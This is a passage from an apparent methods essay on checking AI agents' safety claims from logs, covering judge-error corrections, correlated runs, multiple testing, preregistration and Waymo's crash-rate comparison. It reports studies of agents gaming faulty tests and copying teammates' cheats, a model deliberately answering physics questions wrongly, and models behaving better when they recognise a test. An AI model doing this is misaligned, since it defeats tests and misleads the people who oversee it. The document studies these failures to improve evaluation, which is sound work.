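A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about one violation, so the validator has to add more to measure sensitivity. Adding violations affects which correction she can use. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, subtracts the judge's violation rate from the human rate in the labelled sample and adds the difference to the judge's rate in the log. In its basic form, this works if the labelled sample has the same violation rate as the log.

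Suppose she has people label 1,000 runs, and they find 100 violations and 900 clean runs. The same judge flags 90 of the violations and 9 of the clean runs, or 9.9% of the sample. That is only 0.1 percentage points below the 10% that people found, because the judge's false flags nearly offset the violations it misses. Adding 0.1 points to the 1.09% from the log gives 1.19%, nearly 12 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.1%, because it uses the judge's error rates on violations and on clean runs separately.

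Lee and colleagues demonstrate the same problem in simulations, so they recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction. They acknowledge that it can give wider intervals and suggest narrowing them by dividing the human labels unevenly between violations and clean runs. When violations are rare, most of the labels should go to clean runs, because errors about those affect the estimate far more.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also save work when a developer releases a new version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that, in principle, the validator can reuse the judge's measured error rates for another model, whereas PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference, needs human labels for that model's responses. Reusing the rates assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. This could be false if the new version writes longer transcripts, or deletes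 files through a script instead of a plain command, so people should label at least some of its runs.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The benchmark itself labels each attempt a success or a failure. The researchers studied 13 models on 50 tasks and looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which more capable models did relatively worse. Two AI judges then read the failed attempts and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

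They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. In one of these, the customer's name did not match the database.

The benchmark's strictest score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had started their search with tasks that agents failed. The AI judges also had instructions to consider only failed attempts, so they would not have found grading errors that wrongly passed an agent. The corrected score is more credible than the original, but it could still be too high.

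Even the corrected score doesn't show how an agent behaves when customers push for exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but in the logs, customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle with critics who want to fix faulty benchmarks by writing better ones, but reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A safety claim plainly depends on more than the outcome, because an agent can finish its task perfectly and delete an unrelated file on the way. Other critics argue that only the outcome matters, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success achieved by a dangerous route predicts different behaviour from one achieved safely.

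A more serious objection is that AI judges bring back the problem log analysis was meant to solve, because somebody has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still be a good judge. Their results support this only partly. By the researchers' manual labels, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks and Claude flagged 9. The judges were useful for listing tasks for people to check, but their raw counts of 35 and 33 would have overstated the number of faulty tasks.

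Human reviewers also disagree. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdict matched that of Kirgis and colleagues on only 41. The corrections for a judge's errors all treat the human label as the truth, so they can't remove human mistakes. Two readers will rarely disagree about whether a file was deleted, but they may well disagree about whether "tidy up this folder" gave permission to delete it. The validator should have two people label such runs independently and publish how often they disagreed.

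## Whether the runs are independent and the tests fixed in advance

Even a complete log with correct labels can be weak evidence. If 10,000 clean runs are mostly repeats of a few tasks, or if the agents could see one another's work, they support a much weaker claim than 10,000 independent runs would. A test result also means little if someone chose that test from many after seeing all their results.

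### How much repeated runs are worth

Suppose a validator gives an agent 100 tasks, runs each one 100 times and finds no violations. If the 10,000 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.03%. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, because they share the same features, such as a folder with misleading file names.

To work out how much this matters, score each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of that score, m the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same task. The variance of one task's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

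mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the runs were independent, the variance would be just mσ². Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 480 and the upper bound is roughly 0.6%. Other correlations give very different answers:

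| Correlation between runs of the same task | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 1,681 | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 481 | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

To see where the 0.6% comes from, suppose the agent commits violations on only 3% of all possible tasks, and in a fifth of its runs on those, so that its overall violation rate is 0.6%. A random choice of 100 tasks will include none of the tasks where it commits violations about 5% of the time, and then rerunning the chosen tasks cannot reveal the problem, however often it is done. The 0.6% bound is somewhat cautious, because it would be only about 0.2% if the violation rates of different tasks followed a Beta distribution with the same correlation.

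Repeating each task more times soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.2, ten runs of each task are equivalent to 357 independent runs, and even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to only 500. The validator would do much better to spread her 10,000 runs over 1,000 tasks, which would make them equivalent to about 3,570 independent runs and lower the bound to 0.08%.

All of this assumes the developer's claim covers tasks beyond the 100 she tested. If it covered only those 100, 0.03% would be a correct bound on the average rate across them, but few customers would find that claim useful.

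### Error bars for related runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that AI developers use clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from sample to sample. The clustered version adds a term to the ordinary one for every pair of results in the same group. This term is positive when both results are above average or both are below.

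Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so Miller advises averaging them first instead of counting each as a separate result. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes these decades-old methods easy to apply to AI evaluations.

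However, clustered standard errors don't help when the log shows no violations. Every run scores 0, so no run differs from the average, and both the ordinary and the clustered standard errors are zero. The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is then 0% to 0%, as if the validator had proved that violations never happen.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue, partly for this reason, against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) in small evaluations. Under the theorem, averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For independent results, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For grouped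 results, clustering the standard errors did not fix the problem, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian methods still generally did at least as well as those based on the theorem.

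Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for evaluations with thousands of questions, but a log of thousands of runs is still too small for them if violations are rare. For 2 violations in 10,000 independent runs, the normal interval goes from slightly below zero to 0.048%, while the exact interval has an upper limit of 0.072%.

A Bayesian model that includes groups is called *hierarchical*. It gives each task its own violation rate and assumes these rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the tasks. Suppose that distribution is Beta(1, 49), which has an average of 2%. If the agent commits 3 violations in 10 runs of one task, the model estimates a rate of 6.7% for that task instead of 30%, because ten runs are too few to outweigh the evidence from the other tasks. A task with 10 clean runs gets an estimate of 1.7% instead of zero.

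*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for building hierarchical models, with software that reads logs from the evaluation tool Inspect. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups from the data to measure how much the result varies. On a benchmark of agents, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of reasoning were four times less sensitive to changes in the available data than the bootstrap estimates.

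Even with a hierarchical model, a validator can't estimate from a clean log how much violation rates differ between tasks, and has to get that information from a prior or from other logs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can supply it. In the maths benchmark GSM-Symbolic, many problems are variants of the same template. The correlation between variants was about 0.74, so 100 problems from only ten templates gave much less precise scores than 100 problems from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template version contained the true score about half the time. When Qiu widened them using a correlation estimated from other questions, they contained it at least 93% of the time.

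In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04. A validator therefore can't use a typical value from another kind of task. Qiu also studied task success, which is far more common than a rare violation, and violations may be correlated differently. If the validator has no good estimate of the correlation, she can publish the upper bound for several possible values, as in the table above.

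### When agents copy one another

Giving agents separate tasks doesn't make their runs independent if they can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

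When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of this gap could have arisen because some problems lead to more cheating than others. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the record. When the record showed one accepted cheat, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%.

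Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and Vaid had planted a single cheater. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions. The result depended heavily on the problem, and a validator who counted each agent as a separate trial would greatly overstate the strength of her evidence. Even with a correlation of only 0.05 between agents in the same network, 256 agents provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones.

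For the same reason, the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face after using one message board are closer to one event than to 700. Copying also weakens the evidence from a clean log. If 1,200 agents share a message board and none of them cheats, the reason may be that no agent cheated first for the others to copy.

Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. Results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

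A validator can reduce this kind of dependence by starting a new agent for each run. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. A validator working from a customer log can't change how the agents ran, but she can ask which of them shared a folder, a memory or a message board and treat each such group as one unit.

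### Runs or scenarios?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

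Extra runs make the score on these 25 scenarios more precise, but for a claim about the other tasks customers will give the agent, the sample is the 25 scenarios, however many times each was run. If a model never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat is 11%. If scenarios in the same environment share the same weaknesses, the sample is only 11 environments and the bound is 24%. Both figures treat the scenarios as a random sample, although Gray Swan's researchers wrote them deliberately rather than drawing them at random.

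Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With so much uncertainty, the order of the best models means little, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be luck. The gap between the best and worst models is real even if each scenario counts as a single observation. Each of the 25 scenarios can add at most 4 percentage points to a model's average, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could have come from just one.

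The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the rankings differ between them. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A developer who can choose which benchmark to advertise has a good chance of finding one on which its models rank well.

### Testing many claims at once

Suppose a validator tests 20 true claims at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and the agent is exactly at each limit, the chance that she wrongly rejects at least one claim is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

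The same arithmetic can make an unsafe agent look safe. Suppose the null hypothesis in each of 20 tests is that the agent's violation rate is at or above the limit, and its true rate is exactly at the limit in every test. The agent then has a 64% chance of passing at least one test. If the developer publishes only that pass, it will look like ordinary evidence at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the validator rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This stricter threshold requires more data, so she needs about 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995 to support a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 runs.

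*Holm's method* is slightly more powerful and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, rejecting null hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* aims instead to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the second with twice that, the third with three times that and so on. It then rejects the null hypothesis with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and all those with smaller p-values.

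Suppose four of the 20 p-values are below 5%:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.4% | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.50% |
| 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.75% |
| 3.0% | 0.25% | 0.29% | 1.00% |

Bonferroni and Holm reject only the first claim, while Benjamini–Hochberg rejects the first three. A validator deciding which claims to investigate further may accept a few false rejections, but one about to accuse a developer publicly should probably use Holm.

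*Simes's test* uses the same thresholds as Benjamini–Hochberg to check whether all 20 claims could be true. Here it rejects this because at least one p-value is within its threshold, but it doesn't identify which claim is false. It is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluators who test a model for several dangerous capabilities at once.

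The validator does not need to apply a correction if an agent must pass all 20 tests before release. An agent that breaks any limit would have to pass the test for that limit, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%.

### Choices that no correction counts

All these corrections depend on knowing how many tests the analyst ran. If an analyst runs 40 tests and reports only one, readers can't tell that a correction is needed.

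Suppose an agent completes 2,995 runs a month and its violation rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Each month it has a 5% chance of logging no violations, which would support the claim that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 46%. If the developer publishes only that month's results, nobody can tell from the report that the agent also ran in eleven other months.

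The time window is only one such choice. Three definitions of an unapproved deletion, three thresholds for the judge, four time windows and three rules for excluding crashed runs make 108 possible analyses. An honest analyst may run only one of them but settle on its details after noticing where the violations were. Her p-value then no longer has its usual meaning, because she would have made different choices with a different log.

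AI agents make it easy to try many analyses. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which people to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure depression. The first reported a link (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

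The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that the depression score falls by 0.045 points for every 10 extra units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The experiment was a single demonstration with agents ordered to reach a particular answer, so it doesn't show how often agents would do this unprompted. But a developer who asks an agent to show that a product is safe is giving a similar order.

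Fa and Culjak propose that anyone who uses an agent to support a claim should also have it try to refute the claim, since both now take almost no effort. They cite POPPER, a system of agents that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines the results as e-values to control false alarms. An AI analyst's work may also be easier to check than a person's, because its transcript should list every analysis it tried. A validator can ask for that transcript along with the result.

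### Deciding before opening the log

*Preregistration* means writing down the planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the results. For the file-deletion promise, the validator would record what counts as a violation, which runs she will include, which judge she will use and what result would make the claim fail. She should also say whether the unit of evidence is the run, the task or the environment.

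Vaid's study is a good model. Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid saved a protocol that fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Vaid dated later amendments and gave a reason for each. Vaid applied Holm's method to the comparisons within each experiment, though not across all 17. After the experiments were over, Vaid planned an analysis combining them, but discloses this and treats the original tests as confirmatory.

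Preregistration is less convincing when the log already exists, because the developer may have looked at it before writing the protocol. The developer can avoid this by writing a protocol for future runs, or by asking an outsider who hasn't seen the data to write one.

If there is only one log, the validator can divide it in two, explore one part freely and test the resulting claim on the held-out part. This leaves less data for the test. With 3,000 clean runs she could support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but if she holds out half of them, the test can support only 1 in 500.

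The validator also has to keep related runs together when she divides the log. Qiu at first divided GSM-Symbolic separately within each difficulty level, but GSM-Symbolic uses the same original questions at several levels, so at least 28 of the roughly 35 questions in the exploratory part also appeared in the held-out part at a different difficulty. Dividing by original question removed the overlap. In this case it barely changed the main results, but a validator can't rely on that. In a log of file deletions, she could put all of one customer's runs in the same part.

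A held-out log can serve as a proper test only once. If the claim fails and the developer changes the definition of a violation to fit the log, the new claim needs to be tested on new runs. Gray Swan guards against a similar problem by keeping its test items private, so that they stay out of models' training data.

An analyst who has already tried many versions of an analysis can still publish them all. If the agent stays within the limit in 105 of 108 versions, readers can examine the three exceptions and judge whether they matter. If it stays within the limit in only three, readers will know that the developer's preferred analysis is weak evidence that the agent complies.

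### Room for exploration

Some validators will object that strict rules like these would stop them from finding anything new, because a protocol covers only the failures its author thought of and many serious failures come as a surprise. Searching for new failures does require more freedom, so a validator should be free to read whatever she likes, try any filter and follow up anything odd, as long as she labels what she finds as exploratory.

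A validator can refute a claim of "never" through exploration alone, because one genuine violation is enough, however many searches she tried before finding it. But if she notices a difference in rates while exploring, she needs new runs to test it. If violations seem unusually common on Fridays, for example, the pattern may be real or may be only the most extreme of many chance differences.

Vaid was surprised that 33% of agents cheated in the opening round of the first team experiment, when the shared record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid suspected that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and ran a new preregistered experiment to check. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

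## How far results from one project's own data reach

A protocol written in advance keeps a validator honest about the log she is analysing, but that log usually comes from a single project. A project here means one combination of system, team, task set and logging setup. Suppose a software company lets her study its coding agent, and 100,000 independent runs there contain no unapproved deletion. At 95% confidence, the agent's rate of unapproved deletions at that company is below 0.003%. Another company may organise its folders differently, give the agent wider permissions or write vaguer instructions, and the 100,000 runs don't show what the agent would do there.

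### Counting projects instead of runs

Call a project faulty if the agent breaks its promise there, and suppose that each project's log is long enough to reveal this. If the validator picks k projects at random and all of them are clean, she can use the zero-violation formula with projects in place of runs. The 95% upper bound on the share of faulty projects is 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

| Clean projects | Share of similar projects that could still be faulty |
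|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One clean project rules out very little about other projects, because even if 19 in 20 were faulty, a project picked at random would still be clean 5% of the time. A longer log from the same project makes the verdict on that project more certain, but it doesn't help with the others, because the sample is still one project.

Even these weak bounds require a random sample of projects, which validators rarely get. The logs usually come from the developer's own offices or from customers who agreed to share them, and a company that volunteers its logs may well be more careful than one that refuses. If the developer offers the log of its best-behaved customer, the formula doesn't apply at all.

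A validator may have other reasons to expect projects to be alike. For example, every company may have the same permission program, which blocks unapproved deletions. Her confidence about other companies then comes mainly from the program, so she should check that they have switched it on.

### Why one project can't show how much projects differ

Suppose violation rates vary between projects with variance τ² around some average, and that a single run's outcome has variance σ² within a project. If the validator picks one project at random and measures its rate over n independent runs, the variance of her result around the average for all projects is

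τ² + σ²/n.

Logging more runs from one project shrinks σ²/n, the sampling variance of its measured rate, towards zero, but doesn't change τ², the variance in true rates between projects. If τ² is tiny, one project is a good guide to the rest. With k well-measured projects, an analyst can estimate τ² by adding up the squared differences between each project's rate and their mean, then dividing by k − 1. With one project, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so its log can't show whether projects are all the same or differ enormously.

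A statistical model trained on one project's data may not work on another's. *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) tested this with defect predictors, which learn from a program's past bugs which parts are likely to contain new ones. The study trained predictors on some projects and tried them on others, in 622 combinations drawn from 12 real applications. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) met its criterion for success, which was precision, recall and accuracy all above 75%. A predictor trained on the Firefox browser worked on Internet Explorer, but one trained on Internet Explorer failed on Firefox, so even between two programs that do the same job, a predictor may work in only one direction.

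That was a strict standard, and predicting bugs is a different task from estimating how often an agent misbehaves. Some quantities vary much less between projects. Qiu's correlation of about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project suggests that the choice of project made little difference to success on that benchmark. A validator with a log from only one project cannot tell whether the quantity she is measuring varies a lot or a little between projects.

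### Claims that grew out of the log

Even a claim about one project can be wrong if it was tested on the same log it was drawn from, if later conditions differ from those in the log, or if the validator benefits from a favourable result. These problems have different remedies.

Testing a claim on the log that prompted it is circular. Suppose a developer reads 5,000 transcripts and finds four unapproved deletions, all in folders shared over a network. The developer then claims that the agent never deletes files without approval in local folders. The 5,000 transcripts cannot contain a counterexample, because the developer worded the claim to exclude the four deletions.

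Testing the promise on a held-out part of the log would expose a pattern that arose by chance. But both parts come from the same company, with the same habits and network. If the agent behaves well in local folders only because this company names them clearly, the promise will pass on the held-out part but may fail at the next customer. Testing it on a second project checks for both chance patterns and patterns specific to this company.

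Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that biased reporting can become easier as mileage data accumulate, because analysts have more comparisons to choose from. They recommend that developers publish the human benchmark before their cars have driven many miles, along with the outcomes they will study and a calculation of when they expect significant results. Other experts can then criticise the benchmark before anyone knows whom it will favour. The researchers also want analysts to fix the period a report covers before looking at the results.

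### Conditions that differ from later use

A claim can pass an honestly run test and still fail in use because the test was easier than real use or different from it. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from AI benchmarks. In SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Cybersecurity agents kept improving as evaluators raised the limit on generated text by several orders of magnitude, so a test with a low limit can understate what an agent could do for a customer who sets a higher one.

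Some models also adjust their behaviour to a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. A model could also behave more safely when it thinks someone is evaluating it. Suppose it recognises 80% of its test runs as tests and never commits a violation in those. If its violation rate in ordinary use is 1 in 1,000, the test will show about 1 in 5,000, and more test runs will make that figure more precise without correcting it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models recognise tests, which is partly why Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could disagree about what the better results of newer Claude models meant.

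Logs of ordinary customer runs largely avoid this problem, but customers and their tasks change. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service moved towards busier streets, where the estimated human crash rate was more than 30% above that average. A forecast based on the crash rate during testing would probably have underestimated the later rate.

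### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is one of the most thorough public checks of a safety claim against a company's own records. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes, when more than 1,000 would be expected for human drivers over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

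Waymo had to construct the figure of 3.77 because no database records how often people crash on the streets its cars use. The company starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, so if a third of those miles are downtown, the downtown rate gets a third of the weight.

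Finally, Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which make up 32% of all injury crashes according to a US government study. If police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the adjustment raises the human rate by about 47%. Without it, the human rate would be roughly 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and also reports an 82% reduction for those, so the result doesn't depend much on this choice.

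The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) use 1.27 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Their figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, with no extra weight for busy streets and no adjustment for unreported crashes. Against this lower benchmark, they still found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90% in Waymo's analysis. Their result is based on five Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 43% to 92%.

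### What outsiders can check

Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, which publishes the reports. Waymo also publishes its mileage by area, the report number and severity of each crash it counted, and the benchmark data, so anyone can recalculate the 82% figure or use a different benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues classified the crashes themselves. They began with 1,692 federal reports from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving, events that weren't crashes, and two unusable reports, which left 736. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of these crashes to the police.

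That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, which gave a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Reading the crash descriptions was subjective, and almost all of them had passages blacked out. Teoh and colleagues consider the method too slow to keep up as fleets grow.

Outsiders still have to rely on Waymo for its mileage figures. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and other companies have released little or none. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a former competitor, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The lack of an independent check probably matters little for Waymo, because its injury crash rate would match the human rate only if it had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

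### Criticisms and replies

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects in its headline that human drivers set far too low a bar. The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a robot that beats it may still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. It also cites a study of insurance claims that used a stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent car models, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

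Professional drivers would be another demanding comparison. In a dispute over a report on New York, City Journal argues that Waymo outperforms them too, but Waymo acknowledges that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxis across a wide range of outcomes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of the 31 empty Waymo cars in their sample were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied ones. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Waymo points to the airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The number of passengers therefore can't explain an 82% drop in airbag crashes.

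Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, from analysts concerned that the data cover only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo answers that it excludes freeways from the human figures as well. That makes the comparison fair for city streets but provides no evidence about freeways.

The data also leave a gap on fatal crashes, which Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare separately. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271 million miles, too few to measure a moderate improvement.

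### Five cities as a sample

Waymo's data come from one company, but each city can be treated as a separate project when the claim is about where else its cars would be safe. The reduction in injury crashes is 65% in Los Angeles, 71% in Phoenix, 84% in Austin, 87% in Atlanta and 90% in San Francisco. Having five cities makes it possible to measure how much the reduction varies between them. A standard 95% prediction interval for the reduction in a sixth similar city, calculated from the logarithms of the five crash-rate ratios, runs from about 7% to 96%. The interval for the existing cities combined is far narrower because it doesn't include the uncertainty about how a new city would differ.

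Even the wide interval is calculated as if the five cities were a random sample, but Waymo chose them and none gets much snow. It is therefore of little use for predicting performance in Minneapolis in January.

New locations also start with hardly any data of their own. Waymo had driven about half a million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2024, and Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in those miles, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. With only two crashes, the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. Waymo needed millions more miles to measure the large reduction it now reports there.

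### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to agree on rules for such studies. It makes fifteen recommendations for comparing the on-road record of automated vehicles with a benchmark, and divides the detailed items into required and recommended ones. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. A study must, for instance, deal with differences in how crashes are reported for the automated vehicles and the benchmark, use the same units for both, say where the cars drove and whether a human supervised them, and describe its method well enough for others to repeat it. When researchers can't remove a possible bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look worse.

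The checklist also calls for narrow questions and conclusions. It recommends asking whether an automated driving system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area, because asking whether the system is safer than human drivers is too broad. A study of injuries can't support a conclusion about deaths, and results for one manufacturer don't carry over to another. Studies of cars with a safety driver can't support claims about cars without one. The same should hold for AI agents. If an engineer watched every run and stopped the agent when it went wrong, the log can't show how the agent behaves unattended.

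Staff from Waymo and Cruise helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS, who later carried out the outside recount. Most of the items limit what a company can claim, although companies that help write a checklist could use their position to set themselves easy rules. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation. Following the checklist doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because many items depend on the researcher's judgement, which a reader still has to assess.

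### Who should do the checking

Cruise shows why the validator's interests matter. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California regulators later fined the company after concluding that it had been "less than truthful" about what happened, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). A validator who gains from a good result can mislead people without lying, either by no longer looking for missing records once the numbers look right or by resolving every unclear case in the company's favour.

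Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies that are "checking their own homework". They think publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors verify leading AI developers' safety claims, with deep, secure access to non-public information such as the insides of models, training processes, internal decisions and interviews with staff. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers.

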